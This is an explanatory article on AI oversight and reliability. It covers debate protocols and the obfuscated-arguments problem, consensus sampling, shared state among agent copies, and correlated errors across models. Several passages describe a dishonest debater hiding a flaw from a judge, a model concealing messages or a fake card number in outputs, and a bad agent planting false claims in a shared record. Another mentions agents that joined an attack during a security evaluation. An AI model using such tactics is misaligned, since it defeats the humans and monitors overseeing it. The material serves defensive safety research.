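Discussion can fail even if every honest participant reasons well. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), which grew out of work on debate as a way to supervise AI. In such a debate, one side defends an answer by dividing it into smaller claims, and the other side picks one to attack. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human judge can check. The hope is that any false answer rests on a false claim that an honest opponent can point out.

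A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a flaw without anyone, including the debater, knowing where it is. For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A fast test can prove that the number is not prime without finding either factor. A dishonest debater could still argue that it is prime by splitting the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but would have to factor the number to know which claim to attack, and a random guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

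In this example, the judge could run the fast test. Many questions have no such shortcut, and the judge then sees a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. Valid long arguments look the same, so the judge can't accept all such arguments without accepting false conclusions, or reject them all without losing the true conclusions that need long arguments. Adding honest agents doesn't solve the problem if none of them can locate the flaw.

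Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their protocol no longer requires the opponent to find the false claim. An agent called the prover divides the answer into smaller claims, and a second agent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

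With the large number, the estimator can give each range a 999,999 in a million chance of containing no factor. Together, these estimates imply that about one of the million claims is false, so they do not support the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is cannot do this any better than the estimator.

The protocol's guarantees hold only if the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's and the human judge is right about the small claims at the end. The true answer must also have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the estimates change slightly. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is unstable, because lowering each estimate from 100% to 99.9% reduces the probability of the conclusion to 37%. An argument with several independent lines of support can tolerate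 such changes. No one yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments, so the protocol solves only part of the problem.

### Accepting only answers that several models could have given

A model's output can have flaws that no critic can detect. For example, a model can hide a message in an image or a paragraph so that no practical inspection reveals it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed a way to reduce such risks without judging the output. The method uses the probabilities that several models assign to an answer, so it can detect agreement even if no two models ever produce the same text.

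The designer starts with k models, believes that at least s of them are safe, and does not need to know which. The designer also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Consensus sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would give this answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the answer with the resulting probability.
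4. If the answer is not returned, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

An answer that only an unsafe model would give has very low probabilities under the safe models, so step 3 nearly always rejects it. Step 1 produces a given answer with its average probability over all k models, which cancels the denominator in step 3. The chance of returning that answer in any given round is therefore the average of its s smallest probabilities. This can't be larger than its average probability under any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe answers and all R rounds shows that the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This guarantee holds for any definition of unsafe, and the designer does not have to write one down.

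Suppose there are 100 good answers and one bad one. Models A and B give the bad answer 0.01% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the good ones. Model C always gives the bad answer. With k = 3 and s = 2, each round goes as follows.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance that a round returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 100 good ones | 99.99% | 99.99% | 0% | 50% |
| The bad one | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

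With five rounds, the method returns the bad answer 0.019% of the time and abstains 3.1% of the time. Picking one of the three models at random would give the bad answer a third of the time. The method works even though two samples from A and B rarely match, because it requires only that each model could easily have given the other's answer.

Now suppose that A gives only the first 50 good answers and B only the other 50, with everything else as before. Every good answer has zero probability under two of the three models, so the method never returns one. Over five rounds, it abstains 99.95% of the time and returns the bad answer, the only one that all three models can give, the other 0.05%. The guarantee still holds, because 0.05% is five times the risk of A and B. But every answer the method returns is bad, so a user who retries until it answers will always get a bad one.

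Consensus sampling therefore needs the safe models to overlap. The overlap between two models is calculated by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each answer and adding these up. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R when allowed R rounds. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the basic guarantee then allows a risk of up to 44 times the average risk of the two safest models. A tighter result in the same paper lowers the limit to 10 times that average at this overlap.

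Overlap is high for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers. For long texts it can be tiny, because small differences in style multiply over many words. In earlier experiments, Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method. Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which writes the answer. The resulting distributions would be more alike, though nobody yet knows how much this would reduce quality. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes recording how likely answers are to be accepted after failed rounds and identifying models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task.

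The method also needs models that differ. If all three are copies of the agent in Christiano's example, any given answer has the same probability under each of them. The ratio in step 3 is then always 1, so the method returns the first sample and the failure rate stays at 1%. Consensus sampling protects against a minority of bad models, but it cannot remove a bad answer that the good models are just as likely to give.

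Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images for 30 prompts, in what they call a sanity check. Two sources were ordinary samples from an image model, and the third used the same model to hide a made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The conditions were also favourable, since the two safe sources overlapped completely and the unsafe one gave its own image a probability of 1.

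The guarantee covers one answer to one prompt. With five rounds, an unsafe model can pass at most about 2.6 bits of hidden information through a single answer, but the hidden information and the risk of an unsafe answer can accumulate over many calls. Kalai and colleagues leave longer interactions, including those with agents that act repeatedly, to future work.

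## Keeping every copy able to continue a long deliberation

So far, each group of agents has settled one question at a time. A large program or a long proof requires many decisions that have to fit together, and Christiano noticed that a group can lose its redundancy at the first decision, even when every agent behaves well.

Suppose three agents have to write a program that merges the patient records of two hospitals. Each thinks and forms a good plan. Agent A wants to convert everything to one new format. B wants to leave both databases alone and write a layer that translates between them. C wants to rebuild each patient's record from the logs of past visits. Each proposes a first move, and the group votes for A's, which is a file that defines the new format. The file contains a field that nothing uses yet, but A intends to use it later to mark records that may belong to the same person.

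From then on, the group depends on A. The other two can read the file but don't have the plan behind it, so they might delete the unused field because it looks like a mistake. If A fails at step 40, B and C still outnumber it, but neither has the plan needed to determine step 41.

They might at least notice that A has failed, drop its plan and start again with another. This works for short tasks. If the agent in charge fails on 1% of steps and the others always notice, a program of 100 steps takes 173 steps of work on average, including the abandoned attempts, while a program of 1,000 steps takes 2.3 million.

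### A state that the group builds together

Christiano concluded that reliability amplification needs a stronger property when the agents make a sequence of decisions. The agents must be able to develop a consensus state together that serves the same function as any private state one of them could form, such as a plan and the reasons for it. Any of them can then continue from the consensus state if another fails. In the hospital example, it would include the purpose of the unused field, the order in which to convert the records, and the group's reasons for rejecting the translation layer. The plan could be A's or a new one, as long as all three can work from it.

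He added that a weaker property would be enough. Two agents could share a state that the third doesn't understand, provided that the third can arbitrate if the two later disagree. C would only have to tell which of A and B was still converting the records properly, without knowing how to convert them itself.

The table compares these possibilities. Each agent fails independently on 1% of steps, and a failed agent can return to the shared state at the next step.

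| Who can continue the work | Chance of failure per step | Chance of failure over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1% | 63% |
| A and B, with C choosing correctly between them 90% of the time | 0.23% | 20% |
| All three | 0.03% | 2.9% |

The weaker version depends heavily on the arbiter, C. One of the two agents with the plan fails on about 2% of steps, and C has to choose correctly nearly every time for the group's result to come close to the one in the last row.

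Christiano stated the property as an assumption his scheme needs. He gave no procedure for building a consensus state and no evidence that agents can build one.

### How replicated computer services avoid the problem

Banks and cloud companies run the same service on several machines so that customers notice nothing when one breaks down. In the standard method, state-machine replication, all the machines start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order. They are deterministic, which means a given state and request always lead to the same new state. The machines therefore stay identical, and any of them can take over at any moment.

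Machines that process the same requests in different orders can get different results. An account with £100 that receives a £50 deposit and then 10% interest ends up with £165, but with the interest first it ends up with £160. The machines therefore need a way to agree on the order. If one machine is faulty and can send different messages to the others without their finding out, it takes at least four machines to guarantee agreement. Agents can avoid this difficulty by writing everything in one record that they all read and none can alter afterwards.

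Because the machines are deterministic, they need to agree only on the requests, not on the state. Requests are short, whereas the state of a large service may fill many disks.

Language models usually break this condition because they choose words partly at random, so three copies with the same instructions can make three different plans. Making a model always choose its most likely word doesn't fully solve this. Pai and Xian (2026) note in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* that the output still varies on the compressed models that many providers run.

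To keep several machines identical, engineers have one machine draw a random number or read the clock, then send the value to the others. Copies of a model could share their random numbers in the same way and, on suitable hardware, would form identical plans, but they would also make identical mistakes. Identical machines still protect against a broken disk, because a disk can break in just one of them. An agent's unlucky line of reasoning, however, often comes from the same random choices that make its plan different from the others, so making the plans identical removes much of the protection that several copies provide.

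Another possibility is to give B and C everything that A has written, including its private reasoning. If all three run the same model, this gives them nearly everything A had to work with, since a language model's working memory consists of the text so far. But it also passes on any mistakes in A's reasoning before anyone has checked that reasoning.

Building a state together lets the agents check each part, but it takes much more work than agreeing on an output, because they have to vote on everything that later steps might depend on instead of one line of code. Agents can also agree on the output but disagree about the state. For example, A and B might both vote for the unused field, but A plans to mark duplicates in it and B plans to store old patient numbers there. The conflict would appear only when both began to use the field.

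The agents also have to read what they have agreed. Suppose that each step adds 100 words to the record and that three agents reread all of it before every step. Over 1,000 steps, they read 150 million words in total. Limiting the record to 2,000 words reduces this to 6 million, but the agents then have to decide what to leave out. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which concerns software projects that last for months, describes how an agent typically keeps the plan but loses the reasons for it when the system condenses its history. The agent can still take the next planned step, but it is poorly placed to change the plan when something unexpected happens.

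### Can notes replace understanding?

From September to November 2018, the research organisation Ought tested how well programmers could continue each other's work from a written record. It wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces that make sense on their own. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the experiment. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and a document of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes.

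The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person working alone. But only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so the other 15 received at most 50 minutes each. On one unsolved problem, the group's answer was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code wrongly ruled out a digit, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes.

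A participant later described opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes using the whole ten minutes to read them. The same person made the most progress on self-contained requests in the notes, such as one for a fast test for prime numbers, that did not require understanding the whole problem. Some players began to label their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

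Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with ordinary work, and they thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber also said the low success rate might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay was harder in one respect than Christiano's proposal, because each player arrived with no knowledge of the work, whereas agents that build a consensus state together have all taken part in the discussion. Even so, the relay suggests that a well-defined job is easier to pass on through a record than the understanding needed to find a mistake.

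A small experiment with AI agents in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) is consistent with this. The agents worked on a program that contained two equally plausible login systems. The team had approved one, but nothing in the code indicated which. Agents without a record of the decision chose the wrong one every time, and agents with the record never did. The result was the same for a leading model and a smaller one, though the record only had to convey one fact.

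Agents often fail to pass on work in progress. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes replacement agents that repeated earlier work because they had inherited nothing useful from it. Others overwrote shared files that another agent was still using. In the hospital example, B could fail to take over from A in either way, even though they shared a folder.

### Voting on the work but not on the state

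Pai and Xian tested how well gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, can carry a state. They had it compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The calculation takes 64 rounds and 196 calls to simple tools. Between calls, the model must carry four 32-bit numbers in its context and put them in a new order after each round. One wrong bit at almost any point changes the whole fingerprint.

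In the first version, ordinary code performed every operation exactly, so the model only had to call the tools in the right order and carry the numbers. With one hosting provider, 34 of 105 sessions produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. The other 71 ended without one, many in the first 24 calls, though this count includes some runs the researchers abandoned during development. With another provider, the same model finished only twice and was wrong both times.

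In the second version, the researchers replaced each tool with calls to the same language model. Three separate calls computed each operation, and the majority answer went to the model carrying the numbers. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors. The runs that still failed did so mainly because the model carrying the numbers had miscopied one, put them in the wrong order or skipped a step, so correcting every arithmetic error did not save these runs. Pai and Xian do not give a success rate for the version with voting, so the experiment does not show how often the whole system worked.

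The copies could vote on each operation because every call contained all the information they needed. Only one model carried the state between operations, so no other model could outvote or replace it. MAKER avoided this problem by including the puzzle's new position in every vote.

Voting on the four numbers might help a great deal here too. If slips were independent and equally likely at every call, 21 correct results out of 34 would correspond to a failure rate of 0.25% per call, and three models that voted after each call would finish correctly 99.6% of the time. But some slips were not independent. Seven of the long runs skipped the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47, so three copies could all make the same skip and the vote would not catch it.

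In these tests, gpt-oss-120b succeeded only if each new turn included the model's earlier reasoning in its reasoning channel. When the same text appeared in an ordinary message instead, the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. This may be a quirk of how gpt-oss-120b learned to read its reasoning, but it means that a shared record can fail to replace private reasoning even when it contains the same text.

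### Errors that lead to more errors

A wrong entry in a record may cause errors in later steps that use it, and may also make the agent more likely to make new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated these effects in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

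Models made new errors more often when the history contained more errors. The largest models in the test were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as errors were added. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help, but showing them only the last few turns did, because it removed many old errors from view. Taking a majority vote at each turn helped only slightly.

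Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected by errors in earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. That protection might not apply to a consensus state, because copies are supposed to read and use it.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models that did have to read earlier work. Each model received a hard problem with one or two incorrect solutions and was told to check them before writing its own. The figures below are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

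| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two leading models lost only 2 or 3 points, while some open models lost a third of their accuracy or more. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore their performance. On a number puzzle whose solutions the researchers could compare exactly, the new attempts tended to be similar in structure to the wrong ones. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate with more answers.

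Some newer models are also affected. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports that performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding when the conversation contained a mistake. The conditions were demanding, because the planted mistake on tasks like these was usually the model's own most common one, and the model had already failed the coding problems once. Training smaller models on conversations with planted errors made them much better at recovering, so the weakness is at least partly curable.

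The evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is indirect. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse as the number of steps increased. The decline was smallest when Astra ran in OpenAI's coding tool. Longer tasks are also harder for other reasons, so this does not show that earlier errors caused later ones. The tests on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that earlier errors still cause later ones in stronger models, but to a lesser extent.

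### When the consensus state contains a mistake

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined how long a wrong entry lasts. A small model, Qwen3-8B, numbered the records in a list with its reasoning mode turned off. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count appeared before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

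Three copies reading the same record would all have continued from the wrong count, so their vote would have been unanimous. The reminder worked because it came from outside the record. A group of agents rarely has an outsider who knows the correct state.

Mistakes in a shared record may also weaken the group's protection against new errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a model of repeated attempts at software problems in which errors are 7.1 times as likely once the context contains a failed attempt. If this ratio also applied to the hospital program, a mistake in the record would raise each agent's failure rate from 1% to 7.1% per step. The chance that at least two of the three agents fail on the same step depends on roughly the square of that rate, so it would rise by a factor of 48, from 0.03% to 1.4%. The group would still do better than one agent, but it could expect its next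 failure after about 70 steps instead of 3,400. This calculation assumes that the agents' new errors remain independent. If the record leads the agents towards the same error, as the similar wrong solutions in the number puzzle suggest, the vote protects them less.

Agents that share a consensus state can take over from each other, which agents with separate plans cannot do. But a mistake in the shared state can affect every agent, while a mistake in one separate plan doesn't affect the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how corrupt entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the shared store.

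Some mistakes are easy to catch by checking the facts. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that attempts an unsafe overwrite because its notes wrongly list part of a shared project as unprotected. The proposed system repairs the notes before the agent acts. The hospital agents could likewise open the databases to check a claim about the format of patient numbers, but they have no such test for the claim that converting the records is better than translating between them.

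For claims of this kind, one agent could work out part of the plan again without reading the record, and the group could compare the two versions. Its errors would be more independent of the others' errors, but it would lack what they had learned, including their diagnosis of earlier failures. How the record is labelled may also matter. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models rarely point out an error in their own reasoning but often do so when the same words are labelled as coming from a tool, a user or a stored memory. Relabelling did not make their final answers more accurate, because the models often corrected errors without mentioning them. Explicit objections could still help a group, since the other agents can respond to them.

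Long discussions may disturb the state they are meant to protect. When Serval inserted unrelated text before each step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In a later test with the same kind of interruption, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder of the exact count, and in no runs with a reminder. This result supports restating the agreed state exactly after each discussion, so that agents do not have to reconstruct it from the argument, although the model was small and the reminder was always correct.

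A bad agent could exploit a record that the group checks carelessly. It might propose a harmless line of code and justify it with the false claim that no two patients at the hospitals share a number. If the others vote only on the code, the claim still enters the record, and benign agents may rely on it hundreds of steps later. In a redundant computer, the next vote erases a faulty copy's error. To get similar protection, the agents have to check every reason they add to the consensus state as carefully as the move it supports.

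## When copies fail together

Copies can make the same mistake even when they do not share a record. They may have learned it from the same training data, or the question may be hard for all of them.

### The floor under the failure rate

Suppose each copy of an agent fails 1% of the time, and one in ten of these failures has a cause that makes every copy fail, while the rest are independent. A vote among three copies then goes wrong about 0.12% of the time, with 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.02% from two or more copies failing independently at once. Adding copies can remove the 0.02% but not the 0.1%.

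| Failures that all copies share | 1 copy | 3 copies | 9 copies | Lowest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.03% | 1 in 80 million | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Half | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Testing for shared failures takes a long time when the target failure rate is low. To be 95% confident that they occur less than once in a million decisions, a designer needs about 3 million trials without seeing one.

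Copies can also share a tendency to err. If each copy answers a question correctly only 40% of the time and the wrong copies all agree, a vote of three is right 35% of the time, and larger votes do worse. If the wrong answers are instead split among three alternatives, each given 20% of the time, the right answer is twice as common as any other, and a large enough group nearly always picks it. Voting's effect therefore depends on whether copies fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer when they do.

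### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that the cost of writing every program several times largely confined it to safety-critical systems. The method assumes that programmers who work separately will make different mistakes.

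Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

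Of the 27 versions, six never failed, 17 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and four passed more than 99%. Yet on some inputs eight versions failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the chance of this happening even once in the million tests would have been less than one in 10 billion, even with the highest failure rates that fit those figures. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded computing, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that their data rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

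Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The experiment did have limits. It covered one program, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong. Two versions could therefore fail on the same input by getting different results wrong, and a separate vote on each result might have corrected both. But Knight and Leveson also cite evidence from outside the experiment, a report that engineers had found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe.

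### Why separate work does not give separate failures

The programmers answered a questionnaire about which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble, and their answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already modeled such coincident errors mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The key idea of their model is that inputs vary in difficulty.

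Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions that different people wrote separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty from one input to another. If every input has a difficulty of 0.1%, the variance is zero and both versions fail once in a million inputs. If one input in a hundred has a difficulty of 10% and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1%, but both versions fail once in 10,000 inputs. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

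The formula also applies to repeated samples from one language model, with θ(x) as the chance that a fresh run fails on question x.

Versions built by different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the chance that two such versions both fail as

p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. In the example with one hard input in a hundred, if a different one in a hundred is hard for the second method, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby expect the covariance to be positive in practice.

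Testing can increase the overlap between versions' failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. For example, if every version goes through the same tests, the faults that remain in all of them are the ones those tests miss.

### A claim that survives shared difficulty

Engineers rarely know the covariance, so they can't claim that two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this problem for one kind of design. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so the requirement was that it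 fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might reasonably claim that it probably has no design faults.

Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the simple one contains any design fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. The reactor is then unprotected only if the complex system fails and the simple one is faulty. These events are independent, because whether the simple system has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. The pair therefore fails with probability at most p_A × p_B. If p_A is one in a thousand and p_B is one in a hundred, the limit is one in 100,000.

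This holds when both values are known, but an assessor has only estimates, and the uncertainties in the two estimates may be correlated. Suppose the analysis behind both systems was equally likely to be good or poor. If it was good, p_A is 0.02% and p_B is 0.2%. If it was poor, they are 0.18% and 1.8%. The averages are still one in a thousand and one in a hundred, but the average of the product is 1.6 in 100,000, rather than the 1 in 100,000 given by multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that three estimates are enough to allow for this dependence under assumptions they consider plausible.

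Christiano's ε resembles p_B, because it is the chance that an agent has a flaw on at least one input. It is hard to show that this chance is small for a large language model, because Littlewood and Rushby rely on extreme simplicity, formal proof and extensive analysis, none of which is available for such a model. A short program that can veto an agent's actions is a better candidate for the simple system, but it has to be used where stopping is safe. Two systems that can each stop the work will also stop it needlessly more often than one.

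### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that language models' wrong answers are systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a larger scale, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

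More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, they match on about 74%.

Even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts, because a good test question has a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement, since two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. The comparison with random guessing therefore overstates how much the models have in common, but matching errors make a vote less reliable whatever causes them.

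Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

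Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on 81.3% of them. κ is zero when models agree no more than independent ones would. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 90% of the questions, κ is 0.46. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the trend has continued among the much stronger models of late 2026.

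A more recent test shows that matching errors can make a majority vote less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority 98% of the time. The best model is a demanding comparison, though, because a user without the answer key would not know which one it was.

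At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes from this that the collective "knows" the answer. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because with four options per question, 15 independent random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

When good answers do not match, a group needs a judge, and shared errors affect judges too. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

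### What repeated sampling removes

Sampling one model many times can separate its random errors from its consistent ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided error into bias, the error of a model's average response to a question, and variance, how much individual responses differ from that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has high variance.

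One study collected 320 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each response gave probabilities for the possible answers. The study averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses and compared groups of the same size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. The table applies that rule to models whose error is mostly variance, half variance or mostly bias.

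| Share of error that is variance | 1 response | 3 responses | 9 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| 10% | 100% | 93% | 91% | 90% |

The percentages in the last four columns are the remaining error, measured by scoring the probabilities rather than counting wrong answers. An average that gives the right option a probability of 60% still counts as biased, although a vote that picks the leading option would be correct. Voting can therefore do better than these percentages when the right answer leads, but it does worse when a wrong answer leads because it turns a partial error into a complete one.

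Hägele and colleagues also found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. With larger models, the share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. If the pattern continues, long and difficult tasks will produce more of the errors that redundancy can remove.

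Hägele and colleagues caution, however, that combining attempts is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, since nobody can reset the world for another try. Their tasks also had clear goals, and they worry that bias would come to dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing. Every copy of a model would then inherit the same wrong goal. Their main results concern tasks with known answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether an agent's failures to be benign would be random.

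During a security evaluation in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents joined in. A designer therefore cannot assume that copies of one model will misbehave independently, especially if they can message each other.

### How much diversity helps

Changing the prompt or the sampling settings is the easiest way to make copies differ, but it may not make them differ much. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that one model's outputs remained very uniform despite changes to its prompts and its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. Filtering out suspicious replies may remove some shared failures, as with MAKER's repeated errors in the Towers of Hanoi, but only if those failures leave a recognisable sign.

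Using models from different companies helps more, though the measured effect varies. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by only 2 percentage points on Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both a company and a base architecture raised it by 14 points. Even models there that shared neither gave matching answers on roughly 40% of the questions they both got wrong, three times the rate for random choices. Goel and colleagues also looked at models based on Mamba, which processes text differently from the transformer design most language models use. Their preliminary analysis suggests that even a very different internal design may not be enough.

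Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring measures how much using different models helps in practice. Each of 20 simulated firms picked a language model at random from a set, used it to rank the applicants for a job, and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the agreement was presumably justified, because an applicant with no relevant experience should do badly everywhere. But if one firm's model misjudged an applicant, the other 19 firms were much less likely to correct the mistake than if they had decided independently.

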